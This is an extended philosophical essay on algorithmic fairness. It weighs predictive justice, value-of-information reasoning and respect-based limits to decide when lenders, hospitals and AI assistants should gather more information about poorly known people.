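Loi and colleagues agree that gaps in performance often reflect injustice, but they present two cases that the principle doesn't distinguish. One policing system sends patrols to areas with a history of high recorded crime. Another sends them where evenly distributed cameras have just recorded a crime. Both send more patrols to minority neighbourhoods, and both expose innocent residents to more mistaken stops. The first still seems less fair, even if the two have equal false positive rates. Their explanation is that past crime locations predict future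 ones largely because of segregation and disinvestment, whereas camera footage would be good evidence in a just society too. They advise more caution in using the first kind of evidence to punish people or restrict their liberty.

Someone who accepts a duty to learn more about people with thin files still has a reason to care which facts a system learns. A postcode might make a lender's estimates more accurate for a disadvantaged group, and so help its model pass Lazar and Stone's test, but be predictive mainly because housing is segregated. A record of paying the rent on time would probably be predictive in a just society too.

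### What counts as disproportionate

The principle, as stated, doesn't specify how much accuracy one group may lose for another's gain. Suppose a system serves 900 people from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged one, and a change would cut the error rate by 4 percentage points for the smaller group and raise it by 1 point for the larger. The smaller group's rate improves by four times as much as the larger group's worsens, but the change prevents 4 mistakes and causes 9. Two people who both accept the principle could disagree about whether that loss is disproportionate, and about how much the depth of the background injustice should affect the answer.

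Some improvements don't require weighing one group's gains against another's losses, because nobody loses. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024), which examines fairness measures under EU discrimination law, gives the example of oversampling a minority group, which penalises a model more for its mistakes on that group. It may well be possible to find a model that is more accurate for the protected group and equally accurate for everyone else. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes earlier work for the claim that there are almost always several equally accurate models for the same prediction problem.

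This abundance of models is encouraging, but models with the same overall accuracy can differ in how accurate they are for each group. In the example with 1,000 people, a model that is 9 points better for the small group and 1 point worse for the large one makes as many mistakes as before. A developer who wants to improve accuracy for one group without reducing it for another has to compare the models' accuracy group by group.

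The bigger difficulty is that the only drawback the principle counts is lost accuracy for advantaged groups. A collection of recordings may cost a million dollars, and sharing two years of bank transactions may invade an applicant's privacy, but neither makes the model worse for anyone. Read literally, the principle would require developers to keep collecting data as long as any improvement remained possible, however small. Lazar and Stone's supporters could answer that nobody "could" make an improvement at ruinous cost, or that other duties sometimes take priority. Both answers seem reasonable, but then how much to learn depends mostly on considerations outside the principle.

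### People who belong to no disadvantaged group

Lazar and Stone leave open exactly which groups predictive justice covers, but they describe the principle as political rather than welfarist, and it rests on systematic disadvantage. It therefore doesn't help a wealthy banker who has just moved abroad and has no credit record in her new country. Nor does it help the traveller who wants to spend three days looking at tram depots, since people with odd tastes may have nothing in common except that the assistant serves them badly.

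A supporter can accept this and say that predictive justice is only one reason to learn about people. The traveller's case then needs another argument, and equal consideration of interests could supply one. On this principle, an interest of a given strength counts the same whoever has it. The traveller wants to see tram depots as much as other visitors want to see museums. An assistant that fills every gap in a request with the typical visitor's wishes neglects his interests in favour of theirs.

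A good reply is that the assistant doesn't know which visitor it is talking to. If nine visitors in ten want museums, and all ten care equally, then guessing "museums" does the most good while counting each of them once. The traveller loses because he is outnumbered, which can happen even when everyone gets equal consideration.

I think this reply is right about the guess, but it doesn't justify guessing instead of asking.

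Suppose a question causes each of the ten visitors 1 unit of bother, and a plan that suits the traveller gives him 20 units of benefit. Asking everybody causes 10 units of bother and produces 20 of benefit, so equal consideration favours asking. But nine of the ten would be better off without the question, so a developer that goes by what most users prefer will remove it, in effect giving the traveller's 20 units no more weight than another visitor's 1.

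If the better plan were worth only 5 units to him, the burden of asking would outweigh the benefit, and equal consideration would favour guessing. So this argument supports learning about poorly known people only when their interests, counted in full, outweigh the trouble of finding out, which is close to the economical view.

The problem extends beyond chat assistants. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, observe that the most popular training methods minimise average error, and that developers then judge the results by other averages, such as accuracy. A rule that works well on average may not work for a particular person. Human judgement relies on averages too, but different people make different mistakes, whereas popular software can repeat the same mistake everywhere.

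Suppose ten employers each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same software and follow its result, that chance is 20%. The argument from equal consideration is stronger here because the same person bears every loss.

### The right to be treated as an individual

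Cen and Raghavan's concern resembles a familiar complaint about stereotyping, that it fails to treat people as individuals. That complaint can't apply to every judgement based on group membership. Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, describes a lost five-year-old who sees someone in a uniform, takes them for a shop employee and expects them to help her. The child does nothing wrong in judging a stranger by apparent group membership.

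Two philosophers have proposed versions of the right that avoid this problem. In a 2011 definition that Beeghly quotes, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen says that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant information reasonably available to decide how to treat them. Group statistics count as information, so a lender may use them, but it must also consider what it could easily find out about the applicant.

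Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, also allows generalisation and bases the right on respect for autonomy. His later book sets two conditions: we should give reasonable weight to evidence of how someone has used her autonomy to shape her life, where that evidence is relevant and reasonably available, and we shouldn't judge her choices in a way that disparages her capacity to make them. The loan applicant's history of keeping to a budget would be such evidence, but the average default rate in her postcode would not.

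Both versions depend heavily on the words "reasonably available". For Beeghly, whether information is reasonably available is a practical matter of how easy it is to get and what someone would have to risk or give up to get it. She discusses Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia. In 1965 its managers told staff not to serve troublemakers, and the staff took this to mean anyone who looked queer. An employee could have watched a teenager for a few minutes, or chatted to him, to see whether he was causing trouble. But if the employee might have lost his job for disobeying, the information was arguably not reasonably available to the employee.

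A bank has no such excuse for refusing to look at an applicant's rent receipts. Under this right, large organisations must do more because they can get more information. Lazar and Stone reach the same conclusion for a different reason.

The same words create a loophole. Beeghly imagines a bigot, raised in a closed sect, who sees a gay rights protest from a bus and thinks the worst of the protesters. He satisfies Lippert-Rasmussen's definition because he has no reasonable access to better information, yet his judgement is plainly wrong. Similarly, a lender could say that extra documents weren't available when its own application form had no room for them. Closing the loophole would require an account of when people are to blame for their own ignorance.

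Cen and Raghavan argue that how much inquiry the right demands depends on the risk of harm. Before applying a data-driven rule to someone, a decision-maker should try to rule out that the person is an exception to it. A cursory look is enough when the risk is low. When the risk is high, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception, and harm them only if sufficiently confident that they aren't. Cen and Raghavan cite Woodson v. North Carolina (1976), in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the offence.

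This protects unusual people, at least when much is at stake. The newly arrived banker could ask a lender to look at her foreign records before rejecting her. The traveller is entitled to less, perhaps one question.

It also changes whom the duty protects. Cen and Raghavan argue that decision-makers usually can't identify the exceptions in advance, because they would correct the rule if they could. The exceptions aren't always scarce in the training data. A computer science department that admits students on degree subject and grades alone may miss someone who studied another subject and then worked in the field, even if its records contain many such people. So when the stakes are high, a bank would have to look again at everyone it was about to reject, including applicants it already has a lot of information about. The duty to learn more would then cover anyone a decision might harm, not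 only people about whom little is known.

Critics doubt that a duty to use good evidence explains why ignoring evidence about someone is unfair. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, quote Eidelson's objection that Lippert-Rasmussen's account turns a wrong against a particular person into a general demand for "epistemic conscientiousness". In Beeghly's example, Fatima ignores available information about a cup in her cupboard. She fails to treat the cup as an individual, but she doesn't wrong it. Something else, such as respect for persons, has to explain why ignoring information about a person can wrong them. Cen and Raghavan appeal to dignity, in the sense of respect for what is particular about each person.

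Munch and Knudsen also criticize Eidelson's account, because locking someone up disrespects her autonomy without necessarily ignoring her individuality. They propose that treating people as individuals means taking notice of them as agents, with beliefs, desires and intentions. Judging someone by a social category, without evidence of what she believes, wants or intends, doesn't do this. Their proposal would count against an assistant that infers a user's opinions from her age and education, as the models in Zhong and colleagues' study did, when it could ask what she thinks.

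This argument applies much less to accents, because an accent isn't a belief or an intention, and recordings of other speakers reveal nothing about a particular speaker as an agent. Predictive justice remains the stronger argument in her case.

### Two rooms full of coins

All of this may seem to assume that unequal accuracy is at least a sign of unfairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that a perfectly fair method can be much less accurate for one group than another. He imagines that each person receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random to one of two rooms. The task is to predict how each coin will land. The obvious method is to read the label and predict heads if the number is above 0.5 and tails if it is below. In his example, the coins land in exactly the proportions on their labels:

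| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The method makes twice as many mistakes in room B, although heads are equally common in both rooms. Nobody has treated the people in room B unfairly. Their coins are closer to even, so they are harder to predict, and no other method could be expected to do better. Hedden considers eleven statistical criteria of fairness and shows that this method can violate ten of them at once, including equal error rates. The exception is calibration within groups, which requires, for example, that 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 in each group have coins that land heads.

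Hedden admits that rooms are not like races or genders. Nobody has oppressed people for being in room B, and being there doesn't affect how a coin lands. He also accepts that an error gap may be some evidence of unfairness. But he seems right that one counterexample is enough to show that fairness doesn't always require equal error rates.

His example is less helpful on whether to learn more, because the label gives everything anyone can know before the toss. All the error is noise that no further fact could reduce, whereas lenders don't have such complete information about loan applicants.

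Suppose instead that six of the ten coins labelled 0.6 in room B have heads on both sides and the other four have tails on both sides, and that of the ten labelled 0.4, four are double-headed and six are double-tailed. The labels are still calibrated, and the method still makes eight mistakes. But anyone who turned the coins over could avoid all eight. If a prize depended on the predictions, and the organisers had turned over the coins in room A but not in room B, the people in room B would have a reasonable complaint.

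A calibration check wouldn't reveal the problem. In Hedden's original rooms, someone who ignored the labels and gave everybody a score of 0.5 would also be calibrated, since half the coins in each room land heads. A system can therefore meet the one criterion his argument doesn't reject with almost no information about anyone. Hedden says calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness.

Hedden considers a case where the coins have no labels, and the predictor knows only that coins in room A have a 0.1 chance of heads and coins in room B a 0.3 chance. The predictor could then be calibrated only by judging people by their room, which some people think fairness forbids. Hedden notes that such a conflict will often motivate getting more information, though this may not always be possible. If it isn't, he would rather let the predictor use the room than give up calibration.

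Lazar and Stone agree with Hedden that the coin example involves no predictive injustice, because an innocent statistical fact fully explains the difference between the rooms, there is no background injustice, and nothing is at stake. But they then suppose that people play repeatedly under the same conditions, with benefits and burdens attached. If each correct prediction pays a dollar, someone who stays in room A can expect $80 from 100 rounds, while someone who stays in room B can expect $60. That starts to look unfair, and more so if the people in room B were already badly off because of injustice. Lazar and Stone object more generally that abstract examples sometimes remove the features that cause injustice, and that people then wrongly assume the verdict still holds when those features return.

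Hedden has an answer to the point about dollars. He allows for payoffs in his own example and says that nobody is treated differently because of their room. He would look for any unfairness in the payoffs or in the surrounding society. Hedden disagrees with Lazar and Stone less than it seems. He denies that an error gap is enough to make an algorithm unfair, and they don't say that it is. They object to gaps that someone could have narrowed, and a method that no one can improve has no such gaps.

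### When the best model performs unequally

The pattern in Hedden's coins can also appear in real data. Evaluators commonly report a model's performance separately for each subgroup and treat differences as a sign of unfairness. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that even with unlimited, representative data, the best possible model for every subgroup generally performs better on some subgroups than on others, because the subgroups contain different mixes of people.

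For example, suppose a hospital uses its records to sort patients into those with a 5% risk of a disease and those with a 50% risk, and these risks are accurate for everyone. In group A, 80% of patients are at the lower risk and 20% at the higher. In group B, the shares are 40% and 60%. The best possible yes-or-no prediction is wrong for 14% of group A and 32% of group B. Even with accurate risks, the error rate is higher for group B because more of its patients have a 50% risk, and either prediction is wrong for half of those patients.

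As a further check, Pfohl and colleagues recommend reweighting the comparison to match the mix of patients in the group in question. With group B's mix, group A's error would also be 32%, so the mix explains the whole gap. When they tried such checks on US census survey data, recorded characteristics explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted public health insurance. For insurance, adding race or ethnicity to the model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the other inputs lacked something relevant.

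An error gap alone doesn't show that a model misestimates anyone or is unfair. But Pfohl and colleagues' result concerns the best possible models, which have no bias or variance, and the models used on poorly known people are often far from the best. They warn that their check can miss the failures of such models. Suppose a model never learned to interpret a symptom that is common in group B and rare in group A, because too few people in its training data had it. It will do badly on everyone with the symptom, in either group. Once the comparison gives both groups the same share of these patients, the gap disappears, and the check misses a failure that more data could have prevented.

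Injustice may also have shaped the mix of patients. Pfohl and colleagues point out that social and structural conditions contribute to health differences between racial and ethnic groups. If past injustice put more of group B at uncertain risk, and no further test or record could sharpen the estimates, the model meets Lazar and Stone's standard, and group B's complaint is against the society that made them ill. If a further test would help, the hospital has an avoidable shortfall with an unjust cause, which Lazar and Stone regard as the most serious kind.

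A developer therefore can't tell from the size of a gap whether it has a duty to collect more data. It has to find out why the gap exists, which often requires collecting some. Lazar and Stone hold that understanding a model's underperformance is important for this reason. A developer can have a duty to investigate even if it turns out that nothing more could be done.

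## The case that inquiry should go where it improves decisions

A duty to learn more about people needs a limit, since a lender could always ask an applicant for one more document. On the economical view, a decision-maker that knows little about someone has a duty to learn more only when the expected improvement in its decision justifies the burden of inquiring.

### What a fact is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives the standard formula. In simpler notation:

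value of information = Σ P(e) × max E[U(a) | e] − max E[U(a)]

Here a is an available act, U(a) is how good its outcome would be, and e is a possible result of the inquiry, with probability P(e). E means expected value, and max means the highest expected value among the acts. The first term is the average value of choosing after seeing the result, and the second is the value of choosing now.

Suppose a bank gains $100 from a borrower who repays and loses $400 on one who defaults. It should lend only if the chance of repayment is above 80%. Three people apply, and the bank could read each one's account transactions, which are equally likely to raise or lower its estimate:

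| Applicant | Chance of repayment, as estimated now | Estimate after reading the transactions | Value of information to the bank | Value counting the applicant's interests too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, thin file | 70% | 95% or 45% | $37.50 | $81.25 |
| Ben, thin file | 50% | 70% or 30% | $0 | $12.50 |
| Carla, full file | 80% | 85% or 75% | $12.50 | $0 |

The bank would refuse Ana now. If it read her transactions, it would have an even chance of finding that she is a borrower worth $75 to it, so reading them is worth $37.50. It would learn a lot about Ben too, but it would refuse him whatever it found. When the same act is best after every possible result, the two terms of the formula are equal, so seeing the result first has no value. Carla's transactions are worth reading and Ben's are not, even though the bank already knows Carla far better.

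The formula doesn't specify whose benefits count. In the last column, a loan is assumed to be worth $150 to an applicant who repays it and to cost an applicant who defaults $100. Lending then does more good than harm if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. Ben's transactions become worth reading because they might show that he should get the loan. There is no longer any reason to read Carla's, since she should get the loan whatever they show. A bank that counts only its own profits can therefore apply the formula correctly and still ask the wrong people for more information. As an account of fairness, the economical view is plausible only if it counts the applicants' interests too.

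Skyrms presents a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967: free information never has negative value, and it has positive value whenever it could affect the decision. The proof assumes that the inquiry doesn't change what it investigates. Skyrms's example of a violation is a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. A more ordinary example is an applicant who gives up when the bank asks for another document.

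The proof also assumes that decision-makers know they will use the result properly. Some AI systems don't meet this assumption, such as the assistants that made more unsupported guesses about users when they had longer records of them. Information can make such a system's decisions worse even when gathering it takes no effort.

### Thirteen loan applicants

*Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2020) applies this reasoning to a lender, such as a government agency, that aims to do as much good as possible and pays for both loans and screening from one budget. In the paper's example, the lender has $2,000 and 13 applicants. A loan costs $400, and screening an applicant costs $50. Five applicants have rich credit histories, and a loan to any of them has an expected social value of $750. The other eight have no formal credit history. A loan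 to one of them has a social value of either $1,000 or $0, with equal probability, and screening would show which.

Without screening, loans to the eight are worth $500 each on average, so the lender makes five loans to the people with credit histories, for a total value of $3,750. If it screens all eight, it spends $400 and can expect to find four people whose loans would be worth $1,000 each. Lending to those four uses the remaining $1,600 and produces $4,000.

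The total rises by only $250, but the loans go to completely different people. The lender makes four loans instead of five, all to people without credit histories, and the five applicants it knew well get none.

The plan stays within its budget only on average. There is a 36% chance that more than four of the eight will qualify and the lender will overspend. But screening would still pay under a strict limit. If the lender made at most four loans and gave any left over to people with credit histories, it could expect about $3,860.

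Cai and colleagues don't vary the price of screening in this example, so the following arithmetic extends theirs. Screening someone and lending to them if they qualify costs the screening fee plus, on average, half of $400, and produces $500. With a fee of $50, that is $2 of value for each dollar spent, compared with about $1.88 for a loan to someone with a credit history. The two are equal when the fee is about $67. At $100, screening produces only $1.67 per dollar, so the best plan is to screen nobody. The eight then get nothing, even though about four of them would benefit more from a loan than anyone who receives one.

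A lender might find that unacceptable. Cai and colleagues let it set a floor, which is a minimum expected value that a group must receive. Suppose the floor for the eight is $1,000 and the fee is still $100. The lender could meet it by lending to two of them unscreened, which costs $800. Or it could screen two and lend to the one it expects to qualify, which costs $600. Screening is now the better choice. It leaves $1,400 for the other applicants, and the total value comes to $3,625, against $3,250 without screening. (The $1,400 pays for three and a half loans, so one applicant gets a loan on the toss of a coin.)

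Screening is the cheaper way to meet the floor until the fee reaches $200. So between about $67 and $200, the lender has a reason to learn about these eight people only because it has already decided that they should get something. The fairness requirement here is the floor, and the duty to learn follows from it.

Real lenders have many applicants with different prospects, so Cai and colleagues also give a general method. They prove that a lender can always do best with a threshold rule. After screening, the lender lends to everyone whose estimated value is above a cut-off and draws lots among those exactly on it. If there are floors, each group may have its own cut-off.

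For any given cut-off, choosing whom to screen is a linear program, which computers solve quickly because the goal and the limits are all weighted sums of the quantities to choose, here each applicant's probability of being screened. With a cut-off of $800, for example, screening one of the eight adds $500 to the expected value and $250 to the expected cost. The computer finds the best probabilities within the budget, repeats this for many cut-offs and keeps the best plan. A floor adds another limit. Most of the screening goes to people near the cut-off, because the results could change the decisions about them.

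Cai and colleagues tested the method on German credit records of 1,000 people, 28% of whom didn't own their homes. They supposed that the lender knew only that 60% of the non-owners were creditworthy, and could pay $100 to screen any one of them for a better estimate. The lender had $150,000 to spend and had to produce at least $50,000 of value through loans to non-owners. The best plan was worth $119,000 in total with screening and $102,000 without it. A real lender would probably gain less from screening at first, because the model that produced the better estimates had learned from the outcomes of these same 1,000 people.

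The method also assumes that the lender knows in advance how informative screening is likely to be, but it may have no idea for a group it has hardly ever lent to. Cai and colleagues suggest screening a small random sample to find out. So even someone who thinks ignorance alone creates no duty to inquire has a reason to make some inquiries about poorly known groups, if only to learn whether further inquiry would be worthwhile.

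### When decision-makers choose how much to learn

People who rely on their own judgement tend to learn too little. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025) asked participants in an online experiment to judge whether candidates had scored above a certain mark on a maths and science test. The participants knew each candidate's gender, and the share of men and the share of women in the pool who had scored that high. They could also buy up to five imperfect signals about the candidate's own performance, for 5 cents each.

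An ideal reasoner would always have bought at least three of the five signals about a candidate. The median number participants bought was two, and in nearly a quarter of cases they bought none. Participants who could choose how many signals to buy misjudged 25% of candidates, compared with 16% for those who had to look at all five. When participants could choose, they were least likely to recognise talented candidates from the weaker group in an unequal pool. Those who bought no signals also tended to have the most distorted first impressions, so the people who most needed the information were less likely to get it.

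The stakes in this experiment were low, and a loan officer might take more care. Still, the result is some reason to set the amount of inquiry by a rule or calculation rather than by each official's sense of when they know enough.

Calculating where inquiry is useful can also produce unfair patterns. *Attention Discrimination* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2016) reports field experiments in two countries that measured how much information employers and landlords looked at. Employers put less effort into reading résumés with minority names, while landlords gathered more information about applicants with such names. Both results fit a model in which attention takes effort and people spend it where it seems most useful. An employer who picks a few people from a large pool is looking for reasons to accept someone, and doesn't expect to find them in an applicant from a negatively stereotyped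 group. A landlord who accepts most applicants is looking for reasons to reject someone. An earlier version of the paper points out that stereotyped applicants get less attention where it would help them and more where it harms them.

*Rationally Inattentive Statistical Discrimination* (Echenique and Li, 2022) shows that this kind of inattention can also sustain itself. In its model, an employer faces two groups that start out identical but can't easily learn about everyone. If the information the employer gathers favours one group, that group's members have an incentive to become more productive. Members of the other group have less reason to make the effort, because the employer will probably notice only an outstanding result. The groups then differ in productivity, which seems to justify the employer's choice. Under some conditions, the employer likes this arrangement best.

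A defender of the economical view can reply that these employers and landlords count only their own interests, and that a proper calculation would include the effect on the people they ignore. I think this is right in principle, but a lender that calculates the value of screening each applicant separately will miss effects that depend on how it treats a whole group over many years. Learning about a group may have little value now because of earlier decisions not to learn about it.

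### The duty to inform oneself

A bank that refuses everyone without a credit score can follow its policy perfectly while knowing almost nothing about the people it refuses. Intuitively, it should sometimes find out more. Smith (2014) argues in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting* that subjective deontological theories can't properly explain why anyone should learn more before acting. These theories hold that people have duties, such as keeping promises, and that what those duties require depends on what the person believes about her situation.

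*Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information* (Swenson 2016) quotes Smith's main example. Claire, a human resources manager, has to lay someone off, and justice requires her to choose the least productive employee. If she doesn't know who that is, the second-best course is to lay off the most recent recruit, Max. But Claire knows that she could find out who is least productive, and surely she ought to.

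The duty to inform oneself has to come from other duties that the information would help one to fulfil. Smith objects that a general duty to seek information, independent of those other duties, gives poor advice or too little detail. Wieland (2020) makes the same point in *Ethics of ignorance*, arguing that questioning all one's beliefs is a bad idea and that reflecting "to some reasonable degree" is too vague to be useful.

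Claire will do her duty whether or not she investigates. Investigating would give her a duty to lay off the least productive employee, while without it she has a duty to lay off Max. So investigating would be better only if it were better to take on and fulfil the weightier duty.

Smith denies this by comparing Claire to Devon. One friend asks Devon to look after a cat and another asks him to look after a goldfish, and both could easily find someone else. A promise to look after the cat would be weightier, but that gives Devon no reason to make it. Smith explains this by saying that breaking a promise has negative value, while keeping one has no positive value of its own. If the same is true of Claire's duties, both of her options have zero value.

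Swenson accepts what Smith says about promises, but thinks Claire's case is different. Devon achieves the ideal of keeping all his promises whichever pet he looks after. Swenson compares Claire to a business owner who can't afford to pay a living wage and pays as close to it as she can. The owner does nothing wrong, but it is regrettable that she falls short of an ideal. If Claire lays off Max without investigating, she follows the second-best rule when she could have achieved the ideal of a just layoff. On this account, a bank makes a similar mistake if it refuses people without credit scores when it could check their rent payments instead.

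In *Duty and Ignorance*, Lee-Stronach (2020) objects that Swenson never defines how close an act comes to an ideal. If Claire could learn who was least productive only by violating her employees' privacy, she might get closer to the ideal in one respect and still act worse overall. Swenson also doesn't say how reliable an investigation has to be before Claire must carry it out.

Lee-Stronach's own answer is to calculate the value of information. Claire has no settled belief about whether Max or his colleague Mina is less productive, but she can still think each possibility about 50% likely. Suppose laying off the right person scores 0, as Smith assumes, and laying off the wrong one scores about −1. If Claire acts now, her expected score is about −0.5. If she first investigates with 99% accuracy, it is about −0.01. She should investigate because doing so makes her much less likely to treat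 someone unjustly, even though fulfilling a duty never scores above 0.

This also limits the duty. The investigation is worth 0.49, so Claire needn't carry it out if its moral downsides outweigh that. If it were only 60% accurate, it would be worth 0.1. Lee-Stronach's position seems stronger to me because it lets us work out how much inquiry is enough. It also doesn't require Claire to care only about consequences, since the scores can include the wrong of lying or breaking a promise.

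The approach is less secure when someone's degrees of belief are vague. Lee-Stronach allows Claire's degree of belief to lie anywhere between 40% and 60%, which makes no difference in her case because the investigation is so accurate. But Bradley and Steele show, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, that Good's theorem doesn't always hold for people with imprecise beliefs, under the plausible theories of how such people should decide. A lender's beliefs are likely to be vaguest about poorly known applicants, so the value of information may be hardest to calculate for the people this debate is about.

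### When ignorance is culpable

Someone who fails to make an inquiry they should have made isn't necessarily to blame. So the lender whose application form had no room for extra documents may or may not be to blame.

Most philosophers think that ignorance excuses a wrong act unless the ignorance is itself blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, a fitness centre employee who presses what he thinks is a light switch, starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and breaks her arm. He might still be to blame if he had thrown away the instructions without reading them. Smith calls this a benighting act, something a person does or fails to do that leaves them ignorant later. The lender's benighting act was designing the form the way it did.

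Volitionists hold that a benighting act is blameworthy only if the person knew at the time that it was wrong. If John didn't realise he ought to read the instructions, we have to look for an earlier benighting act that explains why he didn't, and perhaps another before that. The search ends only when we find something he did while knowing it was wrong. Since we seldom find such an act, volitionists conclude that people are rarely to blame for what they do out of ignorance.

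Most other philosophers find this far too lenient, and they have proposed several less demanding tests:

- The person was aware of a real risk that the act was wrong.
- The ignorance came from a vice such as laziness, arrogance or incuriosity, and it was reasonable to expect the person to do better.
- The act showed too little concern for other people's interests.
- The person should have known better, and could have, given their abilities, evidence and opportunities.

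A developer might test its speech recogniser only on mainstream accents. If the possibility of a problem never occurred to anyone there, volitionists would excuse them. Those who ask what the developers could have known would probably blame them, since researchers have published many studies of differences in error rates between accents. If instead an engineer raised the problem and the managers skipped testing other accents because it wouldn't help sell the product, the managers knowingly took the risk to save money, and most of these views would blame them. Volitionists might still excuse them if they sincerely saw nothing wrong in it.

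On the economical view, nobody is to blame for skipping an inquiry that didn't look worth its cost at the time. That might excuse a decision not to record thousands of extra speakers. It is a much weaker excuse for not running a cheap test that would have shown whether the recordings were needed.

### Small groups

The main difficulty with the economical view is that learning about a small group produces a small total benefit. This doesn't affect every kind of inquiry. In Cai and colleagues' example, the lender pays to screen each person, so the break-even fee would still be about $67 if 8,000 people lacked credit histories and the budget grew in proportion. But many ways of learning about a group cost about the same no matter how many people they help.

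Suppose it costs $100,000 to record enough speakers with a particular accent, and the improvement is worth $5 to each person who has it. If a million people have the accent, the total benefit is $5 million and the recordings are worth making. If only 10,000 people have it, the benefit is $50,000 and the recordings aren't worth making, although each speaker needs them just as much. Even if the recogniser worked worse for the smaller group, so that each member would gain $8, the total benefit would be $80,000, which is still less than the cost.

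Questions to individuals can run into a similar problem when a system can't tell in advance whom to ask. Asking every visitor a question was worthwhile when one in ten shared the traveller's taste for tram depots. If only one in a hundred did, the same question would cause 100 units of bother for every 20 units of benefit. (Park and colleagues use related reasoning to work out how many questions a chat assistant should ask.)

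Health economists face this difficulty when they decide which research to fund. *A lesson in business*, an evaluation of a scheme that rewarded employees for physical activity, describes the usual method. Analysts calculate the value per person of removing all uncertainty about whether the scheme is cost-effective, then multiply it by the number of people who could benefit, here the 695,000 employees in Northern Ireland, and by the number of years. The result is the most that anyone should spend on further research. If the scheme could help only 695 people, the limit would be a thousand times lower.

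Pearce, Hee and colleagues (2018), in *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, apply this reasoning to a trial of a treatment for severe haemophilia A, a rare bleeding disorder. About 4,000 patients might benefit from the treatment over 20 years. A conventional trial would need 268 patients, but they find that the best size is 46. The best size falls as the number of patients who could benefit falls, and below about 3,000 it is best to approve the treatment on the existing evidence, without a trial. When they assume instead that the treatment's extra cost is greater than its expected benefit, the best policy for fewer than 640 patients is to keep the old treatment without holding a trial.

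Pearce and colleagues offer this as a way to help small populations, for whom a conventional trial may be impossible. It can help, since patients who get a promising treatment without waiting for a trial may be better off. But the smaller the group, the more its members have to rely on a decision that nobody has checked, and the total benefit will never be large enough to justify checking it.

A natural fix is to give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. *Ethics and health research priority setting*, a literature review, describes one such proposal, in which the social value of research depends on both its expected benefits and how disadvantaged the beneficiaries are. In the accent example, the recordings for 10,000 speakers would be worth making if each dollar of benefit to them counted as two. Each dollar would have to count as 20 for 1,000 speakers and as 200 for 100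 speakers, so any fixed weight leaves some groups too small to qualify. According to the review, the literature doesn't directly address how to trade improvements in everyone's health against reductions in inequality.

A floor like the one in the lending example could protect a group of any size, and predictive justice also avoids the problem, because it doesn't add up benefits. But a floor of $1,000 for eight applicants is just a number somebody chose. The lender can use the value of information to find the cheapest way to meet it, but not to decide whether fairness entitles the eight to $1,000, or to anything at all.

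## The case that respect limits what may be learned about people

Screening might help some of the eight applicants without credit histories get loans, and both views discussed so far count that in its favour. But to find out which applicants are good risks, the lender may have to judge how capable or self-disciplined each of them is. Some philosophers think that treating people as equals can require an institution not to make such judgements, even when they would help the people being judged.

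### Why equals might decline to measure one another

The political philosopher Ian Carter gives the main argument for this limit in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011), starting from a puzzle. If it is right to treat people as equals, they should be equal in some way. The obvious candidates are the capacities that make someone an agent, such as the ability to reason, make plans and take responsibility for them. But people have these capacities to different degrees, so it seems that the best reasoners should have the highest standing.

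Carter avoids this conclusion by basing equal standing on a threshold. John Rawls illustrated the idea with a circle, where a point near the centre and a point near the edge are equally inside. In the same way, everyone whose capacities reach a certain minimum counts equally as a competent agent.

Carter argues that respecting people includes ignoring real differences in their capacities above the minimum when deciding their standing. Respect means treating people as opaque, by paying attention to their outward features as agents and declining to look behind these at how good their capacities are. He calls this opacity respect. It involves "evaluative abstinence", a refusal to act on evaluations of people's basic capacities as agents. As Carter points out in *Basic Equality Revisited* (2021), this doesn't require anyone to deny that the differences exist.

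When people vote, an official generally checks only that each voter is an adult citizen and hands her one ballot paper. Testing voters and weighting their votes by their scores would treat them as unequals, even though some understand tax policy much better than others and the country might choose better governments that way.

The argument won't persuade someone who doubts that people are equals, since they can reply that respect should vary with ability too. Somebody also still has to look closely at people near the threshold, because it can't be applied without knowing who falls below it.

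Cholbi (2023), in *Respect, Self-respect, and Self-knowledge*, argues that respect sometimes requires us not to gather evidence about someone's background, aptitudes or character at all, and sometimes not to use evidence we already have. This is stricter than Carter's definition, which is about acting on evaluations, so a developer might think it lets a system learn anything as long as the results aren't used to rank people. For example, we should delete the last user's browsing history from a public computer rather than read it, and a member of a hiring committee who overhears a candidate say she would accept the job shouldn't let that affect the choice. Someone can pry out of kindness, so the objection isn't only that prying may hurt people.

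In *Intrusive Intervention and Opacity Respect*, Bennett (2018) applies Carter's idea to a proposal to make serious repeat offenders take drugs that would reduce their likelihood of committing crimes. He thinks the state fails to respect offenders when it investigates what would alter their behaviour, and again when it acts on what it finds. If this holds outside criminal justice, it would count against an AI assistant that worked out which appeals to guilt or vanity got a particular user to exercise, even if the exercise did him good.

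Neither philosopher treats the demand as absolute. Bennett doesn't rule out that an emergency could make such treatment necessary, but he thinks something morally important would still be lost. Cholbi similarly allows that other considerations could justify some disrespectful inquiries.

### Assistants, doctors' tools and lenders

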